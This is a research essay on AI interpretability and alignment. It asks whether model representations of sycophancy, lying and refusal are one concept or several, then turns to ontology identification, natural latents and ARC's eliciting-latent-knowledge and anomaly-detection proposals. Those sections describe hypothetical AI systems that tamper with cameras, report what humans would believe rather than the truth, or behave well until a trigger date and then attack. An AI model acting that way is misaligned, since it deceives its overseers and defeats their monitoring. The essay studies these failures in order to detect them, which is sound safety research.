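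*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a direction for sycophancy, calculated from casually worded prompts, captured agreement in general. Steering against it reduced the model's agreement with correct facts by only 3% on casual prompts but by 30% on neutrally worded ones. Testing only casual prompts could easily have made the direction seem specific to sycophancy.

Earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" as a whole does not show that it is one thing. In the separated version of the small network, adding 1 to h raises both outputs by a half, even though one output detects only a and the other only b. Steering along a direction averaged over several behaviours can likewise change all of them at once.

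#### The same components for sycophancy and falsehood

The best evidence that these states form one concept comes from the components that produce them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. It ranked the heads in twelve models by how differently they behaved when a user's belief was right or wrong, and again by how differently they behaved for true and false statements. The median overlap between the top heads in the two rankings was 67%. The paper then used patching to measure the effect of individual connections between heads. In Gemma 2 2B, these effects correlated at above 0.97 across sycophancy, false statements and instructed lying.

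Shared heads need not mean a shared concept, since a head can evidently carry different content at different times. When users expressed opinions on questions without a factual answer, many of the same heads were involved as for factual errors, but they wrote to a nearly perpendicular direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work by Baez and colleagues that also separates factual from opinion sycophancy, by testing how probes and steering directions transfer.

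Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging statements (69% before, 70% after). The heads evidently matter for resisting a user's mistaken belief but not for judging a statement on its own, unless other heads can compensate in the second task. Under the consumer criterion, this difference counts against saying that both tasks use a single concept, even though their patterns of connections are nearly identical.

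Pandey's results seem to contradict the failure of truth probes on sycophantic lying, possibly because the two studies measured the model's states at different times. Pandey recorded the state at the end of the prompt, when the model had read the user's claim but not yet answered. Ying and colleagues averaged the states during the model's own answer. A model could represent the user's false claim much like any other falsehood but represent its own sycophantic answer differently.

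Different kinds of pressure may also lead to sycophancy through different internal pathways. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that flattery and group agreement activate different internal directions. These could still lead to a single later state, just as the two pathways for dog heads join before later layers use the result.

#### One tendency to flatter

In a later paper, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) argue that praise does belong with some other forms of flattery. They compare it with "social sycophancy", which includes validating a user's feelings and accepting the user's framing of a problem. In their view, both express the same tendency to affirm the user, openly in praise and implicitly in social sycophancy. This doesn't contradict their earlier result, because they still treat praise and agreement as separate.

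The argument rests on what the behaviours mean to people, and the paper's measurements support it only in part. Existing scores for social sycophancy predicted which responses human annotators would consider excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.763. A measure designed for praise, which compares the praise given with what the user's contribution deserved, reached 0.919. The behaviours are related, but one isn't a good substitute for the other. A common tendency also doesn't require a common internal state, because training could produce separate mechanisms for praise and validation if human raters reward both.

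According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, a survey by Ye and colleagues found that experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. Counting concepts by human category therefore gives no clear answer for sycophancy as a whole.

### Refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons, such as danger or vagueness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct but related directions, often with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had largely the same effect on how often the models refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. This suggests one concept for whether to refuse and several for how. But the steering was often strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything, which would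 hide smaller differences between the directions.

### The tests that are missing

None of these experiments copied a whole state from one kind of case into another, so there is no interchange accuracy to compare across cases. To run such a test, a researcher could find a question that a model answers falsely to please a user, get the same false answer by instructing the model to lie, and copy the state at the start of one answer into the other run. She could then ask the model why it gave that answer. Its reply would tell her much more than the answer itself, which is the same in both runs. As a control, she could copy in a state from an honest answer, which should change the result if the state matters at all.

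The training criterion has been only partly tested. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy and reduced it by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but probes still transferred between sycophancy and false statements about as well as before. The shared representation therefore seems to have survived the training, but a full test would also measure whether the models became less willing to lie when instructed to.

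In the table, "one" and "several" are the counts that each result favours.

| Cases | Probes and angles | Use by the rest of the network | Swapping whole states | Common training signal | Human category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five types of truth | One for simple statements; transfer fails on harder ones | Weak evidence for several, from steering on factual questions | Not tested | Not tested | One |
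| False statements and sycophantic lying | Several during the answer; closer to one at the end of the prompt | Mixed: shared heads, but silencing them affects only sycophancy | Not tested between the two | Partly tested: post-training reduced probe transfer | One, if both count as dishonesty |
| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | One in early layers; unclear in later ones | Partly separable, with small effects | Not tested | Not tested | Several, since only one is a fault |
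| Sycophantic agreement and praise | Several | Several | Not tested | Not tested | Disputed |
| Eleven kinds of refusal | Several, but related | One for whether to refuse, several for how | Not tested | Not tested | One |

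## Finding a human concept in a model that divides the world differently

In the studies of truth, sycophancy and refusal, researchers start with a human word and look for something inside a model that matches it. Alignment researchers call the general task ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties in an agent's model of the world. The task is hardest when the model contains distinctions that the word doesn't capture. Several internal states may then correspond to one word, and someone has to decide whether the word covers them all.

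### The diamond maximizer

The standard example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an imaginary agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to be exactly definable as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power and no rivals, so the only remaining problem is stating its goal.

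Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build this agent. In its model, a carbon atom is an object with the type number 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers write a rule that counts every object of type 6 whose list contains exactly four objects, all of type 6. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the rule finds nothing to count.

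The commonsense solution is for the agent to reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes) and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem. It also considers an agent that can't make the change because it can only imagine universes made of classical atoms. The simplest explanation such an agent could find for quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on ours.

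An agent can lose track of diamond without discovering new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and according to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it revised any laws of nature.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem is an artifact of the example, because nobody would specify an advanced agent's goals by hand in terms of atoms. The agent would learn what "diamond" refers to from its perceptions, and whatever process taught it the word could find the referent again under the new physics. This answers the simulation story well, but it helps less with cases the learning process never covered, such as one involving carbon.

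### Translating a goal between two models

For very simple agents, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate the goal automatically. The old model and the new one each have a finite number of hidden states, and the utility function U scores the states of the old one. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old states, and then scores each new state s by

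U(φ(s)).

If the map is probabilistic, the score is an average. The method fits φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible. This is an approximate version of the state equivalence used in the theory of computation.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. The best map found in ten runs matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as it should. The map splits the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. An agent that wanted to stand in the second position would therefore value the new second position at 1 and the new middle position at about 0.5.

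De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also relies entirely on prediction. If two new states behave almost exactly as one old state did, the method translates both into that state, even if the people who set the goal would have wanted to exclude one of them.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Arbital raises the question of what a diamond maximizer should do about carbon-14 once it knows about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei contain six protons and six neutrons, which makes them carbon-12. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons. It forms the same kinds of bonds, but it is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. In the new model, "carbon" is a disjunctive representation, and its disjuncts are the isotopes. (There is also a stable carbon-13, which we can ignore here.)

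Under the consumer criterion, whether the carbon isotopes count as one concept or several depends on the science that uses them. Chemistry treats them alike, apart from slight differences in how fast they react. Radiocarbon dating depends on the difference between them, because a living thing stops taking in carbon-14 when it dies, and the share that remains shows how long ago that was. A model that does both chemistry and dating resembles the partly merged network. But the diamond goal is a new consumer that nobody has connected yet. We can learn from the existing consumers which distinctions are available to the goal, but not which ones it should use.

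We could also replace the agent's internal state for a carbon-12 diamond with its state for a carbon-14 diamond with the same number of atoms. Its predictions about bonds would stay the same, but it would predict a weight one sixth higher and expect only half of the carbon to remain after 5,730 years. An agent that wants diamonds to last would prefer carbon-12 because of this decay, even if its goal counts both isotopes equally, so seeing it avoid carbon-14 wouldn't show that its goal excludes carbon-14.

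The training criterion doesn't determine whether an agent's concept of "carbon" includes carbon-14. Natural carbon contains roughly one atom of carbon-14 in a trillion, so an agent that learned "carbon" from ordinary samples never received a signal that depended on the isotope. Its training fits "any nucleus with six protons" and "carbon-12, possibly with a trace of something else" equally well. Fodor found the same gap in the lessons of a student who had never seen a fox.

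Chemists define carbon, like every element, by its number of protons, but they settled on that definition after discovering isotopes. Earlier chemists had identified elements partly by atomic weight, and a definition based on weight would not have been wrong about any atom. The proton definition is also a poor guide for some purposes. Heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen, is still water to a chemist, but an animal that drinks nothing else will eventually die. An agent supplying a town with water should treat the two isotopes differently.

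Arbital compares this to the case of chimpanzees. Suppose we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities instead of whole human beings. Chimpanzees have some of the relevant parts, including empathy and the ability to plan, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Even if we knew every fact about their brains, we would still have to decide how much to care about them. Whoever rewrites the definition makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. Carbon-14 involves the same kind of decision, which is easy to miss because few people have strong feelings about it.

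Arbital suggests that it may help to separate the task of re-attaching "carbon" to the clear cases, at least carbon-12, from the task of recognising doubtful cases and asking people about them. The first task looks like a technical problem, and it would have a solution if some concepts were bound to appear in any good model of the same world.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts do have this property. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, this matters because people's values concern latents in their own models of the world, such as other people's happiness, and not the low-level state of the universe. An AI can pursue those values only if something in its model matches those latents. The hoped-for application, described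 in *The Plan*, is to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts and direct the AI's search for plans at it.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, for example measurements of two distant parts of a container of gas. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the observations are independent of each other once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

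The second, redundancy, is that we can work out Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions when the gas is in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either part of the gas, and once we know it, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part don't help us predict those in the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. If it is, anyone who knew how Bob's latent worked could calculate hers from it.

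To prove this, we fix a value of Bob's latent, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent by mediation. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, so it is independent of itself and must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

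If Alice's latent and Bob's are both natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so each determines the other. Any two natural latents over the same observations therefore carry the same information and differ only in how they label it. Unlike the other criteria, this one can give only one count for a fixed set of observations, provided that the conditions hold exactly.

### When a difference splits a concept

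Suppose the state of the world is a, b or neither, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Let D record only whether the state is "a or b". D is true half the time, and a and b are then equally likely, so knowing D leaves an average of ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the state.

We can measure how badly a latent fails each condition. The mediation error is the information that the two observations still share once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see only the less informative observation. In each row below, the observations also contain noise that is independent of everything else.

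| What the observations reveal | D: mediation error | D: redundancy error | Exact state: mediation error | Exact state: redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal only D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both reveal the exact state | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reveals the exact state, the other only D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

D is natural in the first row. In the second, both observations distinguish a from b, and D can't explain their agreement, so the exact state is natural and D is not. In the third, only one observation distinguishes a from b, and D is still natural because that distinction explains nothing in the other observation. A difference between a and b therefore splits the concept only when both observations reflect it.

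To apply this to carbon, let a be pure carbon-12, b be pure carbon-14 and "neither" be gold. Suppose someone cuts a sample in half and tests each half. If she tests whether each half burns, she learns only whether the sample is carbon, so "carbon" is the natural latent. If she weighs atoms from each half, she can learn the isotope from either one, so the isotope is the natural latent. If she weighs atoms from one half and tests whether the other burns, "carbon" is the natural latent again.

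The third test gives a reason not to split a concept every time an instrument finds a difference within it.

### What noise does to the count

Real observations are usually noisy, and noise usually rules out an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip and a copy of it that is replaced by a fresh flip 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. But because every combination of results is now possible, no variable except a constant is a function of each, so there is no exact natural latent.

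Wentworth and Lorell show that if one latent has a mediation error of m bits and another has a redundancy error of r bits, the first determines the second to within m + 2r bits. Their example is two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so m is 0 and the bias must determine the majority result of the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

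That is a small error, but larger ones can leave the count open. Suppose that both observations reveal D perfectly, but each distinguishes a from b only with a certain accuracy, and they make their mistakes independently. D then has no redundancy error and the exact state has no mediation error, which leaves one error for each:

| Accuracy in telling a from b | Mediation error of D | Redundancy error of the exact state |
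|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

At 90% accuracy, an analyst who accepts errors of up to 0.25 bits would have to accept both D and the exact state as natural, although D merges a and b and the exact state separates them. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the two latents to differ by up to 0.16 + 2 × 0.23 = 0.62 bits, because they differ by only 0.5 bits. An analyst who accepts errors of only up to 0.1 bits would reject both. One approximate natural latent can therefore have a single concept where another over the same observations has two, which can't happen with exact natural latents.

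Errors of about this size may be unavoidable for some concepts. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies pairs of noisy measurements that follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. It measures redundancy slightly differently, as the information the second measurement adds about the latent once we have the first. For a latent that explains all of the agreement between the measurements, this amount grows towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only if they are identical. Similarly, when we estimate the bias of a die, a second, equally long run of rolls halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the first run was. This hardly matters for the bias, since it only sharpens an already precise estimate, but in the example with a and b, half a bit is the entire difference between one concept and two.

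### Choosing what to observe

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Given that division, neither can change the number of concepts by redefining words. But a chemist who burns both halves of a sample of carbon and an archaeologist who weighs atoms from both will find different natural latents, without either being mistaken. To settle whether "carbon" is one concept, they would first have to agree on which observations matter.

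I think this is still progress, because the new dispute is more specific. If the programmers wanted diamonds for drill bits, the relevant tests would be for hardness, and the isotopes would belong under one concept. If they wanted jewellery, they would presumably also test for radiation.

The theorem is also somewhat reassuring about ontological crises. When an agent learns nuclear physics, its predictions about radioactivity change, but its new model may still match the old one on observations of combustion and bonding. If "carbon" was natural over those observations, any latent in the new model that fully explains how they are related must determine whether something is carbon, however strange that latent looks. The new model therefore still contains the old concept, though someone has to find the function that extracts it.

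The two agents' predictions have to agree very closely for this to work. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of evidence, which is little for a system of this size, and each agent has a latent that is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. But the first agent's latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

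A commenter replies that this is how it should be, since one short scientific paper can lead researchers to change their whole picture of a system. That seems right about the two agents, who do hold different theories. But it means that similar predictions on average don't guarantee similar concepts.

Rare cases cause a related difficulty. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. It proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of cases, and small changes to the proportions don't affect how natural it is, then it is also approximately natural for each kind of case separately. This is close to a test for whether two disjuncts share a concept, although the post doesn't explain how to apply the theorem to redness.

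The guarantee weakens as a case becomes rarer, because the error on one kind of case can be as large as the overall error divided by that kind's share of the mixture. If carbon-14 makes up a trillionth of the data, an overall error of a thousandth of a bit permits an error of a billion bits on carbon-14, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. To get one, a researcher would have to test mixtures with much more carbon-14.

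### Whether there is a boundary to find

A more basic objection applies to any automatic method of ontology identification. Suppose a method takes people's answers to easy questions about diamonds, where nothing such as a tampered camera could mislead them, and finds a classifier inside the agent's model. The classifier never returns a wrong "yes", and it returns a correct "yes" in at least one case that people could not have judged. We could add that case to the examples and run the method again. If this kept working until no cases were left, we would have an answer to every question about diamonds, including whether carbon-14 diamond counts. But the original examples contained nothing about carbon-14 or about what people value, so it is hard to see where the answer about carbon-14 could have come from. The method seems to depend on "diamond" already having a true boundary that covers every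 case.

One weakness in this argument is that improvement can continue forever without covering every case. Each round might add only diamonds one atom larger than the last round's, so the process would never reach carbon-14.

A better reply is that the boundary can leave some cases undecided. The classifier could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and the agent could choose only plans that lead to a clear "yes". A diamond maximizer could build with carbon-12, avoid carbon-14 and still make almost as much diamond, so no one would have to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon.

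This works well for diamonds, but the classifier still has to identify which cases are ambiguous. Suppose a procedure rebuilds an object as its mirror image, down to the molecules. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog might pass every medical examination and then starve because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. The classifier would need some information about what people want for their dogs to treat the diamond as a clear case and the dog as a doubtful one. It could treat every unfamiliar change as ambiguous, but then it would rarely give a positive answer for anything new.

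When a goal is ambiguous, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of the possible meanings. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its new model. If its old definition described them as made of basic carbon atoms, it will have the same trouble finding them as it had finding diamonds.

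## Telling apart two causes behind one internal state

The difficulty with carbon-14 was that nobody had decided whether the goal should include it. In other cases, people know exactly which disjunct they want but can't tell which one holds. The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, and it also involves a diamond.

### The diamond on camera

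*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

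Footage can show an undisturbed diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. An internal state for "the footage will look good" is therefore a disjunctive representation that covers both cases, but the diamond's owner wants only the first.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it answers "yes" whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people. The training cases fit both reporters, just as the lessons fit both concepts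 for Fodor's student, who had seen only dogs.

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting honest answers from the predictor. The name presupposes that the predictor has the knowledge, which seems reasonable because it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somewhere.

### Looking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to avoid training a reporter. Researchers collect cases where the diamond appears safe and really is. They find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts footage of a safe diamond in those cases. When the predictor makes the same prediction in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies, and treat the case as suspect if it doesn't.

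Suppose the normal explanation is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The researchers don't need to have anticipated fakes.

A real explanation would probably combine many mechanisms, and the training data might contain a little tampering. The proposal handles this with a small number ε, larger than the share of good-looking cases tampering could account for. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of those cases could be the complete set of good mechanisms. The method flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

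For example, suppose the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because the lock held (9.5%), because a guard dog scared the thief away (0.4%), or because of tampering (0.1%). If ε is 0.2%, a set of mechanisms must explain at least 99.8% of cases. The first three explain 99.9%, so a set can leave out tampering, and the method flags it. Without the dog, the other mechanisms explain only 99.6%, so every acceptable set includes the dog, and the method doesn't flag it. If ε were 1%, a set could leave out the dog, and the method would wrongly flag it. If ε were 0.05%, every acceptable set would include tampering, and the method would miss it.

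The researchers don't have to say which mechanism is tampering, only how rare it is, but the result depends on how finely they divide the mechanisms. If they listed a thousand kinds of lock separately, each would explain about 0.01% of cases, and even an ε of 0.2% would flag them all. They therefore have to decide how to count mechanisms before they can use the method to tell the two disjuncts apart.

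### What counts as a different mechanism

"Mechanism" is supposed to mean the kind of reasoning that leads to an output, rather than the output itself. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that learned to add small numbers and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, it is using the same mechanism on a new input.

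His example of a new mechanism is an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and plans to attack after that. Training stops at day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always has the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, even if nobody can tell what the AI is about to do.

Xu acknowledges that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it processed a date in a new year. This is manageable if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. With a million clean examples, something absent from them should turn up only about once in a million cases, so the method can flag everything new without raising many false alarms. But an AI in use will also encounter kinds of situations that training never included.

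Filan objects that a description general enough to cover good responses to new situations may also cover bad ones. Someone learning chess has thoughts she has never had before, but at a high level she is reasoning as usual. The same is true of an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over and finally does. The proposal makes a splitting error if it treats every new chess defence as a new mechanism, and a merging error if it treats "does whatever serves its plans" as a single mechanism.

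The Center recognised this problem in its original proposal. If no one tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence against the first robber is as new as tampering with the sensors. The Center suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, both readings depend on its being there, whether nobody came or the defence worked, but when a robber fakes both readings, they agree because of the robber. The method would flag a case only if the two readings agree for a new reason. This resembles using two observations to define a natural latent.

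*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formalizes a related idea for ordinary data. Suppose rain determines the level of a river, which determines the flow downstream. If the gauge shows an odd level but the flow still fits the rainfall, one bad reading is more plausible than two mechanisms changing together. This reasoning works well for accidents but is much weaker against a planner, which may well arrange several changes at once so that the readings fit.

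#### Objections to the definition

The Center hopes to define a mechanism through "heuristic arguments", which explain why a computation behaves as it does without strictly proving it. Ramana Kumar points out that an explanation in terms of weights could still apply when the diamond is gone. The circuits that usually track whether an object persists might do something different in an unusual case and still produce the same footage. Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, replies in a comment under the proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022) that the method has to consider every acceptable part of the explanation, so it fails only if all of them also cover the new case. He asks for a concrete example and doubts that there is one.

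Kumar also argues that the proposal is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but if it knows, presumably the usual explanation doesn't apply. The complaint is fair as long as "know" and "explanation" are both informal. It would be much weaker if someone defined "explanation" independently, because people could then test the method on actual tampering without deciding what the predictor knows.

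### Primes that aren't

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano's best candidate for two mechanisms that might be impossible to tell apart concerns a quick way to recognise primes.

To apply the Fermat test to a number n, we pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when we divide by n. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8, so 9 fails. Every prime passes for every a. Most other numbers fail for many choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them.

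The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these primes gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For p = 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. These all divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0. In either case, a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by their product, 561.

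"Passes the Fermat test" is a disjunctive state because a number that passes is either prime or a Carmichael number. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to cameras that show happy people, primes to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampering.

#### A better test

The Miller-Rabin test separates the two by looking at earlier powers. If n is prime, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1. For 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

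| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Each power is the square of the one before. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. We can also find factors from this, because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

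The 67 can also appear during the Fermat test itself. A common way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 is to work through the binary digits of the exponent from the left, which produces 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰. The remainder is 67 at 2¹⁴⁰ and 1 at 2²⁸⁰, and the final result is the same as it would be for a prime. The distinguishing information is present in the intermediate steps, like neuron g in the merged network, but the test doesn't use it. Recognizing that 67 matters requires a fact about square roots that the Fermat test doesn't rely on.

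Christiano finds the example of Fermat's primality test worrying even though a better test exists. Mathematicians used Fermat's test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s, and he sees no obvious automatic way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one. Similarly, a network could learn to predict good footage without anyone being able to learn how to tell apart the two causes of that footage.

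#### A case that is easier to separate

In his 2022 comments, Christiano describes a case where a mechanical trick works. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) is ps − qr. It can be zero because both products contain a zero, as with rows (0, 3) and (0, 5), or because two non-zero products cancel, as with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). To find out which, we replace the non-zero entries with random numbers and keep the zeros. In the first case the determinant is still zero, and in the second it almost certainly isn't.

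The equivalent method for the Fermat test is to try another a, but this fails for Carmichael numbers because they pass the test for every a coprime to them.

Christiano also considers a circuit that outputs 1 if A or B is true, scrambled so that nobody can follow it. One can tell A from B efficiently by unscrambling the circuit and inspecting it, but someone who has only the scrambled version may find it very hard to discover how. Christiano therefore separates the claim that an efficient discriminator always exists from the claim that specifying it takes no more information than specifying the circuit. The second claim, if true, would give more hope of finding the discriminator by training.

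### What search does to a merged target

Carmichael numbers are so rare that the Fermat test is an excellent test for primes for most purposes. It can become less reliable when someone searches the numbers that pass it for a prime with an extra property. Suppose that 1,000 primes and 1 Carmichael number pass, and that half of Carmichael numbers have the property. The table shows how many primes and Carmichael numbers the search would be expected to find for different shares of primes that have the property.

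| Primes with the property | Expected primes | Expected Carmichael numbers | Carmichael share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 99.8% |

The test is the same in every row, and 99.9% of the numbers that pass it are prime. But most of the hits in the third row are Carmichael numbers, because they are 5,000 times more likely than primes to have the property.

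In the vault example, the extra property is that a plan produces good footage even when the robber is skilled. As robbers improve, fewer honest plans achieve this, while faking the footage may get no harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* predicts that bad actions would eventually outnumber good ones among actions that look successful. A merging error that affects one case in a thousand in ordinary use can then affect most of the plans a search selects.

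In the third row, even if a detector caught 90% of Carmichael numbers and flagged no primes, Carmichael numbers would make up a third of the remaining hits. The detector would have to catch about 99.8% of them to bring their share below 1%.

When the predictor can't predict the effects of tampering, the AI's failure to tell that tampering from safety is ignorance, and more training data would fix it. Such tampering is also less dangerous, because nothing makes the search favour it. The danger comes from plans for which the predictor correctly predicts good footage, for a reason that nobody can separate from the normal one.

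Another way to reduce the danger is to make tampering harder. If only 1 in 10,000 Carmichael numbers had the property, the same rate as for the primes in the third row, they would make up 0.1% of the hits, the same share as before the search. The Center considers adding sensors to do this, but worries about a world where only better defences stop the most capable AIs from tampering.

### From a 20% guess to work on explanations

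In late 2022, Christiano saw about a 20% chance of a usable general theorem that all distinct mechanisms are efficiently distinguishable, one strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, but didn't consider this strong evidence for the theorem, because it is hard to look for a counterexample without a definition of "distinct mechanism".

Nobody has proved such a theorem since. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, reports that no one has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture. The author can't say how it would work, and the Center has mostly set it aside while studying why models perform well in the first place.

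That work has produced more precise statements, such as the conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in n zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have about 1,000 examples. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random circuit to have none. The conjecture is that every circuit with no examples has a reason for this that a computer can check quickly, while for 99% of random circuits no supposed reason would pass the check.

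Even if this is true, it would show only that striking regularities have checkable reasons. It would not solve the vault problem, which requires telling which of two reasons applies in a particular case.

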